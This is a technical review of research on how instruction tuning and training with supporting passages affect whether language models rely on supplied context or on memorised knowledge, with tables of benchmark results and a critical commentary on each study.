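| Training data | Model | Needle recall | SQuAD | DROP | MT-Bench |
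|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | TinyLlama-1.1B | 98.5 → 99.2 | 59.2 → 61.4 | 27.4 → 27.8 | 3.73 → 3.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama-2-7B | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.0 → 78.3 | 33.9 → 33.9 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama-3-8B | 89.6 → 94.0 | 82.2 → 83.9 | 42.2 → 43.2 | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat | TinyLlama-1.1B | 100 → 100 | 72.9 → 74.8 | 31.0 → 31.0 | 3.90 → 4.11 |
| UltraChat | Llama-2-7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 82.7 → 85.1 | 37.9 → 37.6 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
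| UltraChat | Llama-3-8B | 100 → 100 | 83.9 → 85.1 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 7.24 → 6.85 |
| WizardLM | TinyLlama-1.1B | 92.5 → 99.3 | 59.9 → 62.8 | 27.5 → 28.4 | 4.28 → 4.30 |
| WizardLM | Llama-2-7B | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 34.1 → 34.4 | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| WizardLM | Llama-3-8B | 98.5 → 98.7 | 87.7 → 87.9 | 46.9 → 47.9 | 7.11 → 7.53 |

The most striking result is that recall more than doubled for Llama-2-7B on ShareGPT, but this is unusual. The median gain in recall over the nine pairings is less than one point, partly because several models' recall was already almost as high as it could be. Ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT had damaged Llama-2-7B's recall far more than the other two models', and the researchers don't explain why. The same model still answered 76% of the SQuAD questions, whose passages are short, so it probably had trouble mainly with long texts.

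The gains on SQuAD are smaller but more consistent, with all nine models improving by 0.3 to 2.9 points. All nine also improved on QuAC, by up to 1.6 points. On DROP, five improved, two stayed the same and two got worse. Training with the indicator thus avoids most of the harm that steering did to DROP scores, but it helps little on tasks that require more than finding the answer.

The model with the largest gain in recall also had the largest drop in MT-Bench rating, 0.75 points. Both Llama-3-8B models trained on conversations (ShareGPT and UltraChat) lost about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the other six ratings rose. Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful, since the preprint gives two ratings, 3.74 and 3.83, for what appears to be the same TinyLlama model. The 0.75-point drop is much larger than that 0.09-point discrepancy.

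The researchers appended the indicator to every MT-Bench question, including those that have little to do with any supplied text. Users might avoid the loss by leaving it off such questions, but they would have to know in advance which requests need it, which the researchers name as a limitation. The researchers don't report how the same models perform without the indicator.

They also varied the threshold for TinyLlama on ShareGPT. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the model did better on SQuAD, QuAC and DROP than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and results differed little between the three thresholds. Its MT-Bench rating fell from 4.08 to 3.68 as the threshold rose. The researchers suggest that a stricter threshold selects examples that differ more from the rest of the data. The model may then associate the indicator with other features those examples share, such as a particular style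 of response.

### Where the bias comes from

The claim about the training data is firmer in the published abstract than in the earlier one on the preprint's web page. In the earlier abstract, the bias "can be learned from" examples that agree with the model's internal knowledge and rely less on the user's context. In the published abstract, it "can be traced to" examples whose response depends minimally on the user's instruction. The preprint and the published abstract both mention three fine-tuned models and four context-dependent tasks.

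One argument for the claim is that context-dependent examples are rare. The results for Llama-2-7B only partly fit the idea that rarity is the main cause, which predicts lower recall after training on datasets with a smaller share of these examples. ShareGPT has the smallest share and led to the lowest recall. But WizardLM has at least as large a share as UltraChat, and the model found only 73.8% of the needles after ordinary fine-tuning on WizardLM, compared with 98.5% after UltraChat, even though the WizardLM test was easier, with texts of at most 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. WizardLM's much shorter examples may explain its low recall, but ShareGPT has the longest examples of the three datasets and still led to lower recall.

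The remaining examples, whose responses have low scores, may be recall-only questions, requests for poems or questions with redundant passages. The researchers didn't count these types separately, so their data can't show which of them teaches the model to neglect the user's turn.

The other argument is that the indicator works, which shows that a model can learn from the labelled examples to make better use of the user's text. But the unlabelled examples stayed in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that they caused the bias. If the labelled examples have longer instructions, and responses that copy more words from them, the model might simply learn to copy when the indicator is present. That would improve recall even if the bias had another cause. Attaching the indicator to a random 10% of the instructions, or to the longest 10%, would test this.

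To establish the cause, an experimenter has to change the training examples and measure the effect on the model. Goyal and colleagues removed predictable responses, and the fall in context reliance nearly disappeared, though they didn't study the template. Lee and colleagues compared models trained with and without context.

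## The same instruction data with and without its passages

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice each on the same instructions and responses, once with a relevant passage in every example and once without the passages. Each run went through the data three times. Any systematic difference between the two versions of a model should therefore come from the passages.

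The data came from Self-RAG, an earlier method that trains a model to retrieve documents and criticise its own answers. The Self-RAG training set consists of ordinary instruction data with supporting passages added to individual sentences of the responses. Lee and colleagues kept about 29,000 examples that had a relevant passage.

One instruction is to give a fact about recycling, and the response says that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018 and compares this weight to over 90 billion bottles. In the version with passages, the model first receives a text on recycling in the European Union that contains both figures. The other version leaves out this text, so the model has to produce the figures from memory. If it doesn't know them, it can lower its loss only by memorising them.

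### Scores on questions with a passage

The researchers tested both versions on 11 datasets and supplied a passage with every question. For ten of the datasets, the score is the percentage of outputs that contain the correct answer. In NQ Conflict, the passages contradict the usual answer and the model should follow them, so the score there measures how much the model relies on the context. The arrows in the table go from the score after training without passages to the score after training with them.

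| Base model | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict | Datasets where training with passages did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 | T-REx (69.8 → 60.2), SWDE (82.3 → 81.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 | Natural Questions (48.0 → 46.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 | HotpotQA (60.0 → 54.2), SQuAD (62.7 → 60.5) |

Training with passages did worse in only 5 of the 33 comparisons, and no dataset appears twice in the last column. On T-REx, which tests facts that link two entities, Llama 2 lost almost 10 points while the other two base models gained. The losses therefore don't show that training with passages reliably hurts on any particular type of question.

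Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 8.6 points on the two datasets they chose as especially difficult, compared with 4.8 on the other nine. Nearly all of the 8.6-point gain comes from NQ Conflict, where the average gain was 15.1 points. The gain was only 2.0 points on the other difficult dataset, CORG, which contains complex, interrelated facts. Training with passages thus helped most when the passage contradicted the model's memory.

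The effect also appears in larger models trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The score on NQ Conflict rose from 60.5% to 79.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 65.2% to 83.1% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

AdaCAD, a correction applied while the model is running, didn't replace training with passages. It adjusts each prediction by comparing what the model would write with and without the passage. On NQ Conflict, it raised the score of the Llama 3.1 model trained without passages from 60.7% to 70.7%, slightly below the 72.3% reached by training with passages but without AdaCAD. Combining the two raised the score to 84.7%. For Llama 2, AdaCAD lowered the score of the model trained without passages from 54.1% to 35.9%.

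The paper gives no scores for the base models, so the 21-point gap could mean that training with passages raised context reliance, that training without them lowered it, or both.

### The position of the passage and the loss

In the main experiment, the passage sits inside the assistant's turn, directly before the sentence it supports, and the loss counts only the words of the response. Tests used the same layout, which was new to the models trained without passages. Lee and colleagues also tried other arrangements with Llama 3.1.

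| Passages in training | Position | Loss counts the passage | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| Yes | Assistant's turn | No | 61.5 | 72.3 |
| Yes | User's turn | No | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| Yes | Assistant's turn | Yes | 55.9 | 47.0 |
| Yes | User's turn | Yes | 50.3 | 33.6 |

Moving the passage to the user's turn made almost no difference as long as the loss excluded the passage. Wang, Bai, Peng and Hsieh had found that instruct models attend less to text in the user's turn. If fine-tuning causes such a bias, training on responses that use the user's text apparently prevents most of its effect on these questions.

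Counting the passage in the loss had a much larger effect. Chatterjee and colleagues had found that putting some weight on the prompt often improves general benchmark scores, but they didn't test knowledge conflicts. Here, a model trained with full weight on the passage followed conflicting passages less often than a model trained without passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can predict the words of a passage only by storing their content, so this training teaches it to memorise passages instead of using them. Consistent with this, counting the passage in the loss gave equal or better results on questions without a passage.

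The size of the harm is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), reports what appears to be the same model as the fourth row, with identical scores on seven of the 11 datasets. But its score on NQ Conflict is 67.0% instead of 47.0%, and its average is 59.2%, which is higher than the average for the model trained without passages. In both versions, leaving the passage out of the loss gives better results.

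### Attention and hidden states

To see how the two kinds of training change a model's processing, Lee and colleagues gave the models questions from Natural Questions, each with a passage, and recorded which part of the input received the most attention for each word the models generated.

| Part that receives the most attention | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 23.6% | 60.6% |
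| Response so far | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| Anything else | 25.3% | 7.7% |

This measure records only which part of the text gets the most attention as each token is generated, so it can exaggerate a small shift. If the passage's share of attention rose from 0.45 to 0.55 at every token, and the rest went to the model's own earlier words, the measure would jump from 0% to 100%. The direction of the change still fits the test scores, and the passage's percentage rose while those of the model's earlier words and the rest of the input fell.

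The other measure compares the model's internal state with and without the passage. At each layer, a transformer represents a token as a vector, its *hidden state*. Let $h$ be the hidden state when the model has the passage and $h'$ the one when it doesn't. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the passage left the direction of the state unchanged, and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1, the similarity was 0.83 after training without passages and 0.55 after training with them. In the model trained with passages, it was about 0.3 in the early layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that this model takes in the passage early, which changes the input to all the later layers.

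A low similarity shows that the passage affects the model's state, but not that the answer comes from the passage. An irrelevant passage might change the state just as much. The model trained with passages had never seen an example without one, so a missing passage could put it in an unusual state, which would account for part of the difference. Comparing its states for two passages that support different answers would avoid this problem.

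### What the models memorised

Lee and colleagues suspected that a model trained without passages stores more of its training data in its weights. To test this, they needed training facts that the model could not already know, so they made a counterfactual version of the dataset. GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, then a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words supporting it. For true-or-false questions, the researchers reversed the answer. They then asked GPT-4o, in a fresh conversation, to choose whether the passage supported the original answer or the new one, and kept only the examples where it chose the new answer. About 96% of the true-or-false examples and 98% of the others passed. The dataset cost $77.83 to generate.

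They then trained two models on the original data and two on the counterfactual data, one of each pair with passages and one without. For the test questions, GPT-5 rewrote 1,000 of the training examples as sentences with a blank at the end. Each model answered questions about both the original and the counterfactual facts, with and without a passage.

When tested without a passage, the model trained on invented facts without passages did much worse than before on the original facts and much better on the invented ones, as it had replaced some of its old knowledge with the new. The model trained on the same invented facts with passages kept more of the original facts and memorised fewer of the invented ones. When tested with a passage, whether true or invented, the models trained with passages did better than those trained without them.

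The training loss explains why passages reduce memorisation. Suppose that a model gives an invented answer a probability of 0.01 without the passage and 0.9 with it (illustrative numbers). Without the passage, the loss on the answer is 4.61 nats, and training can reduce it only by changing what the model has stored. With the passage, the loss is only 0.11 nats, so storing the answer can reduce it very little. Li and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2022, when PaLM learned to follow altered passages but almost never gave the invented answers without them.

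In the crossed experiment, the model trained without passages forgot more of the original facts, at least when the training facts contradicted them. This corrects an explanation in the earlier version of *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, which proposed that a model trained with passages gradually forgets what it knew because it no longer needs to recall it. Such a model may do worse from memory mainly because it has memorised less of the fine-tuning data and had less practice at recalling facts.

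### The cost when no passage is available

Training with passages lowered scores on ordinary questions asked without a passage. This creates a trade-off for developers whose users only sometimes supply a document. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of getting good results both with and without one.

One approach was to mix examples with and without passages. The total number of examples stayed fixed, while the share with a passage was set to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A larger share generally improved scores on questions with a passage and slightly lowered scores on questions without one. A mix of about half and half gave the most balanced results.

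The other was to keep both models and route questions that come with a passage to the model trained with passages, and the rest to the other model. Over nine datasets, tested both with and without passages, routing averaged 56.7% and the best mixed model 55.6%. Lee and colleagues attribute the 1.1-point gain to keeping the two abilities in separate models. But each separate model also sees twice as many examples of its kind as a model trained on a half-and-half mix of the same size. The earlier version of the paper found that scores kept rising with the number of examples, up to the full 29,000, so the additional training could account for some or all of the gain.

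To avoid running two complete models, the researchers repeated the comparison with LoRA, which needs only two small sets of added weights on one shared model. Routing averaged 54.5%, compared with 53.0% for a model trained on both kinds of data, 52.9% for one trained with passages and 50.2% for one trained without. These figures don't fit the paper's other results. Routing differs from the model trained without passages only on questions that have a passage. On those questions, the paper's scores for the same nine datasets show an average advantage of 2.7 points for the model trained with passages, so routing could not have gained 4.3 points over the model trained without them.

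The router also checks only whether a passage is present, not whether it is useful, so it sends a question with an irrelevant search result to the model that relies more on the supplied text. When the researchers supplied up to 20 retrieved documents per question, the advantage of training with passages shrank, and they suspect that irrelevant documents misled the model. They list unreliable passages as a limitation and warn that a model that follows its context closely will also follow harmful context.

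Training with passages did not lower scores on seven general benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding, where the two Llama 3.1 models averaged 71.6% and 71.2%. (The published averages of 68.4% and 68.2% still include an eighth benchmark that appears only in the earlier version.) These benchmarks don't test open-ended requests, such as asking for advice or a letter. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) tested such requests after fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on datasets whose responses depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following score dropped by 37.9%. Shorter responses explained only part of the drop, which was still considerable among responses of similar length. That experiment also gave the model new tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues kept the instructions the same, so the passages may not have caused the drop.

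### Transfer to images

A *vision-language model* answers questions about images. Lee and colleagues built theirs in a common way, starting with an existing language model and an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. They first trained a small connecting layer to convert these vectors into input for the language model, then trained that layer and the language model together. The image becomes another kind of context, which a model can also ignore, describing what such pictures usually contain instead.

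The researchers gave the models trained with and without passages identical image training. None of the models had been trained on images before. Those trained with passages scored higher on most measures of how well a description matches the picture. With Llama 3.1, the share of correct statements in detailed captions (*precision*) was 57.2% for the model trained with passages and 52.6% for the one trained without them. The share of reference details that the captions mentioned (*recall*) was 56.5% for both.

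Given a picture of an arcade machine, the model trained without passages added two people enjoying the game, who aren't in the picture, while the model trained with them mentioned the machine's buttons. Such errors tend to come late in a caption, where the gap between the two models was also widest. This fits the attention measurements, since a model that attends mostly to its own earlier words may continue a plausible story instead of describing what is in the image.

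The gains varied greatly between tests. On POPE, a set of questions about objects in pictures, they were less than one point for all three base models. On LLaVA-Wild, where a GPT model grades free-form answers, they averaged 8.8 points under the original grading instructions and 18.1 after the researchers told the grader to penalise invented details heavily. The main results use the 18.1-point figure, so the headline gain depends partly on the grading instructions.

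One measure may even show the opposite. The paper treats a higher "Hal" score on the AMBER benchmark as better, but the score appears to be the rate of responses with a hallucination, so lower would be better. If so, training with passages improved Llama 2 (from 38.8 to 30.5) but made Llama 3.1 (39.8 to 47.2) and Qwen (34.4 to 40.2) worse. AMBER's combined score still rose for all three.

### Why passages can help when redundant passages do harm

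Lee and colleagues describe the passages in their original data as agreeing with what the models already knew, and training on them increased context reliance. Goyal and colleagues blamed this kind of training example for a decrease in context reliance. Lee and colleagues suggest an explanation for the different results in a footnote, where they write that the training data in the earlier studies contained no external knowledge. But Goyal and colleagues also observed the decrease when every training example had a context, both on a subset of Alpaca and on SQuAD.

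Lee and colleagues compare finished models trained with and without passages, while Goyal and colleagues follow individual training runs over time and then change which examples a run contains. Invented figures for context reliance show how the results can all be true.

| Training data | Highest value during training | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, without passages | 60% | 55% |
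| All examples, with passages | 85% | 70% |
| Context-critical examples only, with passages | 85% | 82% |

Comparing the finished models in the first two rows shows that passages add 15 points. During the run in the second row, however, context reliance falls by 15 points, and deleting the redundant examples prevents most of that fall. Passages help overall as long as the context-critical ones do more good than the redundant ones do harm. Lee and colleagues trained for three epochs and report no earlier checkpoints, so they would have missed a rise and fall during their runs.

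A true passage can also contain information the model lacks. The figure of 3.67 million tonnes is correct, but a model with seven billion parameters probably can't produce it from memory, so the recycling example might well be context-critical by the perplexity test. Lee and colleagues don't describe testing which training answers their models could already give, so their data may contain many such examples.

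In a further experiment, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* trained Llama 2 with passages on three datasets: the original one, the counterfactual one, and one about invented entities that the model could not have encountered. The original data produced the highest context reliance. This is harder to reconcile with the account of Goyal and colleagues, because if unpredictable answers teach a model to rely on the passage, the original data should have produced the lowest.

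| Training data, all with passages | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2 | 75.1 |
| Counterfactual | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| Invented entities | 47.1 | 47.0 |

(The paper's text gives the last average as 49.1, but the individual scores average 47.1.) On NQ Conflict, the model trained on invented entities did even worse than the Llama 2 model trained without passages, which scored 54.1%.

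The datasets differ in their sources as well as in how well their facts match the model's memory. The original passages come from Wikipedia, as do many of the test passages, whereas GPT-4o wrote the other two sets. It wrote the paragraphs about invented entities from lists of their properties, which probably made them more uniform than ordinary instruction data. Training on them could teach a model to extract answers from that kind of text without helping it with others. The published paper leaves out this comparison.

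A direct test would be to measure perplexity on the Self-RAG examples without their passages, then compare a model trained without the most predictable quarter to one trained without a random quarter. The instructions and the sources of the passages would then stay the same. Testing regular checkpoints would show whether the model comes to rely less on context during training with passages.

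## How the amount of context in training divides knowledge between weights and prompt

Training with passages made Lee and colleagues' models better at using a passage but worse at answering without one. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) focus on this tradeoff in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They varied how much useful text models received in training, then tested the models with helpful text, misleading text and no text.

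Their hypothesis, the *Information Abundance Paradox*, is that a model has less reason to store information in its weights when the training context already supplies it. A short proof supports part of this. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for a model reading $k$ tokens to keep its expected loss at or below $\rho$. If a longer context of $m$ tokens includes those $k$ tokens, then

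$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

A model with a longer context can ignore the extra tokens and make the same predictions with the same weights, so extra text never raises the minimum amount of knowledge the weights must store. But training doesn't search for the weights that store the least. A model could memorise a fact and also learn to read it from the prompt, so only experiments can show whether longer contexts make models store less.

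### Longer windows in pretraining

Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on long documents, using context windows from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Every run processed 10 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without supporting text rose as the window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Performance on language-understanding tasks peaked at the same window size, and next-token prediction worsened beyond about 8,000 tokens. The turning points were statistically significant at all four model sizes.

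The fall in accuracy without supporting text fits the hypothesis, but a lack of practice with short texts could also cause it. The multiple-choice questions average only 65 tokens. If one document fills each window, a model with a 512-token window makes about 20% of its training predictions with fewer than 100 tokens before them, compared with 0.3% for a model with the longest window. The best window also grew with the length of the test texts, from 512 tokens for a test whose examples average 28 tokens, to 2,048 for one averaging 88, and 8,192 for one averaging 504. Putting long, unrelated text before the questions would help separate the two explanations, since it should improve the accuracy of a model that lacks practice with short texts but not of one that never stored the facts.

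*Oblivionis*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, also studies why longer training contexts can do harm. Uzunoglu and colleagues summarise its explanation as being that additional context helps prediction but is harder to learn to use when data and model capacity are limited, which doesn't require the model to store less in its weights.

Released models show a similar pattern. Long-context versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open model OLMo 3 did significantly worse than their short-context versions in 20 of 24 comparisons on general benchmarks. However, the long-context versions had also been trained further, so the context window was not the only difference.

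### Relevant and irrelevant text in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments largely avoid the problem of length by varying how relevant the text is. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They trained each model separately on each subject with 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

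For each question, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote eight sentences that support the correct answer and eight that point to a wrong one. One question asks which condition is most likely to produce symptoms similar to anxiety (the answer is hyperthyroidism). A supporting sentence explains that an overactive thyroid produces too much hormone, and a conflicting sentence suggests that long-term malaise can look like an anxiety disorder. The paper calls each sentence a document, although all eight together usually come to fewer than 230 tokens.

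The number $k$ counts the relevant sentences in each training prompt.

| Training condition | Text supplied with each question |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| $k=0$ | Eight sentences from another subject |
| $k=4$ | Four supporting sentences and four from another subject |
| $k=8$ | Eight supporting sentences |

The tests gave the model either no context, the eight supporting sentences or the eight conflicting ones, and the correct answer was the same each time. A model scored in Lee and colleagues' conflict test by following the passage, whereas here a low score with the conflicting sentences suggests that the model relies heavily on the context. The score doesn't distinguish the wrong answer that the sentences favour from other wrong answers. The conflicting sentences also never name an answer, so this condition tests whether a model can be misled, and a user would want the model to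 resist the misleading text.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Test context | Before fine-tuning | No context | $k=0$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 23.4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 0.6B | Supporting | 60.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| 0.6B | Conflicting | 15.3 | 26.9 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| 14B | None | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
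| 14B | Supporting | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 14B | Conflicting | 36.9 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

Training with relevant context helped both models when the test context was also helpful, and hurt them when the test context was missing or misleading. Training with irrelevant context had much less effect. The 14B model scored almost the same after training with eight irrelevant sentences as after training with no context.

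Four relevant sentences gave most of the benefit. For the 14B model, replacing the four irrelevant sentences with relevant ones did not raise its score with supporting text, and lowered its score without text by 3.9 points.

### Model size and the balance of gains and losses

The next table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points, between training with $k=0$ and training with $k=8$.

| Model | Supporting text | No text | Conflicting text |
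|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +26.1 | −5.4 | −16.7 |
| 1.7B | +11.1 | −3.6 | −14.5 |
| 4B | +6.6 | −5.3 | −16.7 |
| 8B | +5.6 | −1.7 | −18.0 |
| 14B | +3.5 | −6.3 | −14.5 |

At every model size, training on relevant text raised scores with supporting text and lowered them without text or with conflicting text, although the decline without text was not statistically significant for the 8B model. The gain shrank steadily as models grew, partly because larger models already answered most questions correctly with supporting text, while the loss with conflicting text hardly changed. Training on relevant text was therefore a worse tradeoff for the larger models in this experiment. In economics, the 14B model gained nothing with supporting text (84.9% in both cases), while its score fell from 73.0% to 67.1% without text and from 55.9% to 47.4% with conflicting text.

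These results are the opposite of the bias towards memory that Goyal and colleagues found. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model could answer almost two thirds of the test questions without supporting text, so much of that text must have been redundant. But it answered 85.4% with the text, so the text was still more reliable than memory, and training would tend to strengthen the model's use of it. The paper compares only finished models, so reliance on context could have peaked and then declined during these runs.

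### Stored knowledge or a changed habit

The fine-tuning results don't directly show that the models stored less. The reported percentages imply about 140 to 180 test questions per subject, and so only about 560 to 730 training questions. The test questions were new, so memorising the training answers could help only indirectly. Lee and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by asking about the training facts.

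Training the smallest model with $k=8$ barely changed its accuracy on questions asked without text, while training it without context raised that accuracy by almost nine points. With $k=8$, the model may have learned less that it could use without text. The 14B model trained with $k=8$ fell five points below its score before fine-tuning, so it had either lost knowledge from pretraining or become worse at using it. An unfamiliar prompt format doesn't explain the fall, because the $k=0$ model had also never seen a question without text during fine-tuning, and it scored 64.7%.

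Uzunoglu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Each transformer layer has attention and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token separately. Earlier research links feed-forward networks to stored facts. The gradient determines how training changes the weights. Compared with training without context, training with $k=8$ shifted the gradient from the feed-forward networks towards attention in all 20 combinations of model and subject.

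The researchers then retrained the three smallest models with $k=8$, updating either only attention or only the feed-forward networks. Updating only attention gave scores 2.2 to 9.0 points higher with supporting text, but 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with conflicting text. Without text, its scores were 1.9 to 2.9 points lower, a difference that was significant only for the 4B model. The choice of which part to update therefore affects how much a model relies on the prompt, but these results are weaker evidence about where the missing knowledge would have been stored.

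More useful context in training makes models more dependent on it for some tasks but not others. In a separate experiment, very small models learned four kinds of symbol manipulation from prompts with varying numbers of worked examples. For operations on strings of bits or letters, more examples in training widened the gap between test scores with correct examples and scores with misleading ones. For digit arithmetic and a simple cipher, the gap stayed roughly constant. The researchers suggest that dependence develops when the examples offer an easier solution than learning the rule. They infer this from smaller gradients during training, which measure a solution's simplicity only indirectly.

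### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already observed a model shift from relying on its prompt to relying on its weights within a single training run. *In-context learning* means using examples in the prompt to solve a task without changing the weights. *In-weights learning* means storing the solution in the weights during training.

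In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from scratch to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and another three all showed a second character. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it.

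Two tests distinguished these strategies. The in-context test showed two characters and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1, so memorised labels were useless. The in-weights test kept the trained labels but removed all examples of the ninth image's character from the prompt.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped the same kind of run after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

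Adding layers didn't prevent the decline in in-context learning, but adding more characters slowed it. A penalty on large weights appeared to stop it within the period tested, but left the model with little or no in-weights learning. Widening the models also slowed the decline, so the researchers suspect that in-context and in-weights learning compete for capacity.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer model with two labelled images in each prompt. One test swapped the two labels, creating a small knowledge conflict. The model first followed the swapped labels and later returned to the trained ones.

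Even then, the model still used the prompt. When the correct label was absent from the prompt, the model scored barely above chance. It had learned to use memory to choose between the labels in the prompt. A language model doing the same would answer "Kuwait" from memory only if the passage mentioned Kuwait, as the altered passage about the Gulf War does. Goyal and colleagues' tests don't distinguish this behaviour from ignoring the passage altogether.

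### How far the parallel with instruction tuning holds

Both settings include training examples that a model can solve by reading the context or by remembering the answer, and in both the model uses context less while standard measures of training still improve. The image task also resembles the second route in Goyal and colleagues' one-layer theory, because the model needs the labels in the prompt at first, but they become redundant as it memorises them.

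The 2025 experiments support one part of that theory, which is that memory must predict the answer better than reading does. In the original task, the model had to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than recognising an exact copy. When Singh and colleagues put an exact copy of the final image in the prompt, in-context learning persisted, even though the model could still have memorised the labels. If instruction tuning works the same way, making the relevant information easier to find in a passage should reduce the later decline.

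The image experiments can't explain why context reliance starts to decline so early in instruction tuning. The image models began with no knowledge of the labels and learned them through repetition. The main dataset had 32,000 images, so by 500,000 steps, still before the peak in those experiments, the model had predicted a label for each image at least 15 times on average. In instruction tuning, context reliance on the quotations peaked during the first pass through the data.

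Another theory of transience is also hard to apply to instruction tuning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that training always moves towards memorisation, and that a partly learned version of the memorising solution happens to generalise. But instruction tuning starts from a model that has already memorised a lot, so its early rise in context reliance needs a different explanation.

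In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning peaked later in their image task when some characters were much more common than others, and stopping training early left a model that used both the context and its weights. But with an extreme imbalance, in-context learning never appeared. They suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay the loss of in-context learning in large language models, which they didn't test.

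*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) also finds that an uneven distribution of facts helps models use both their weights and the context, but only when combined with repetition within documents and a moderate amount of inconsistency. The inconsistency may help because copying from earlier in a document doesn't always predict what comes later, so the model also benefits from storing facts in its weights.

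## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

In most experiments so far, researchers trained the models themselves and knew what the training data contained. Developers seldom publish that much about the models people use, but many release both a base model and the instruct model made from it. Comparing the two shows how much all the training in between changed the model's reliance on context. Wang, Bai, Peng and Hsieh had compared such pairs on finding a sentence in a long text. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared them on knowledge conflicts, using Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

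All three instruct models followed a false one-sentence statement much less often than their base models did. When the same false claim appeared in a longer passage, both the base and instruct models followed it nearly every time.

### The same false fact as a sentence and as a passage

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built the dataset of test facts in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. It presents each false claim in a terse and a coherent form. In the terse form, the model has to continue the text "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The coherent form adds details that support the claim. For example, a passage about Russia says that Tokyo is the capital, that the official government website lists it as such, and that the city has the royal palace and the seat of government. The model then has to name the capital.

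Pandere and colleagues kept only facts whose true and false answers are each a single token, because part of their analysis required it. This left 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about which sport an athlete plays. They counted an output of up to ten tokens as following the context if it contained the false answer. The table gives the percentage of outputs that followed the context, first for the base model and then for the instruct model.

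| Model | Terse sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

With the terse sentence, the instruct models mostly gave the remembered answer instead of the one in the context. Some outputs contained neither answer, but in Gemma these rose only from 0 to 48 of 870, which could account for at most 5.5 points of the 50-point fall in answers from the context.

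Both versions of each model received the same text without a chat template, so the template can't explain the difference. But the results don't show how the instruct models would behave in a chat, where the template may reduce their attention to the user's text.

### Repetition and phrasing

The passage and the sentence differ in more than coherence. The passage repeats the false answer three to five times. It also ends with a question and the start of an answer, whereas the terse prompt ends with an unfinished copy of the false sentence. Experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that both differences could matter. When they wrote the false sentence twice, every Pythia model they tested preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. Pythia models are base models, so this doesn't show that repetition would have the same effect on an instruct model.

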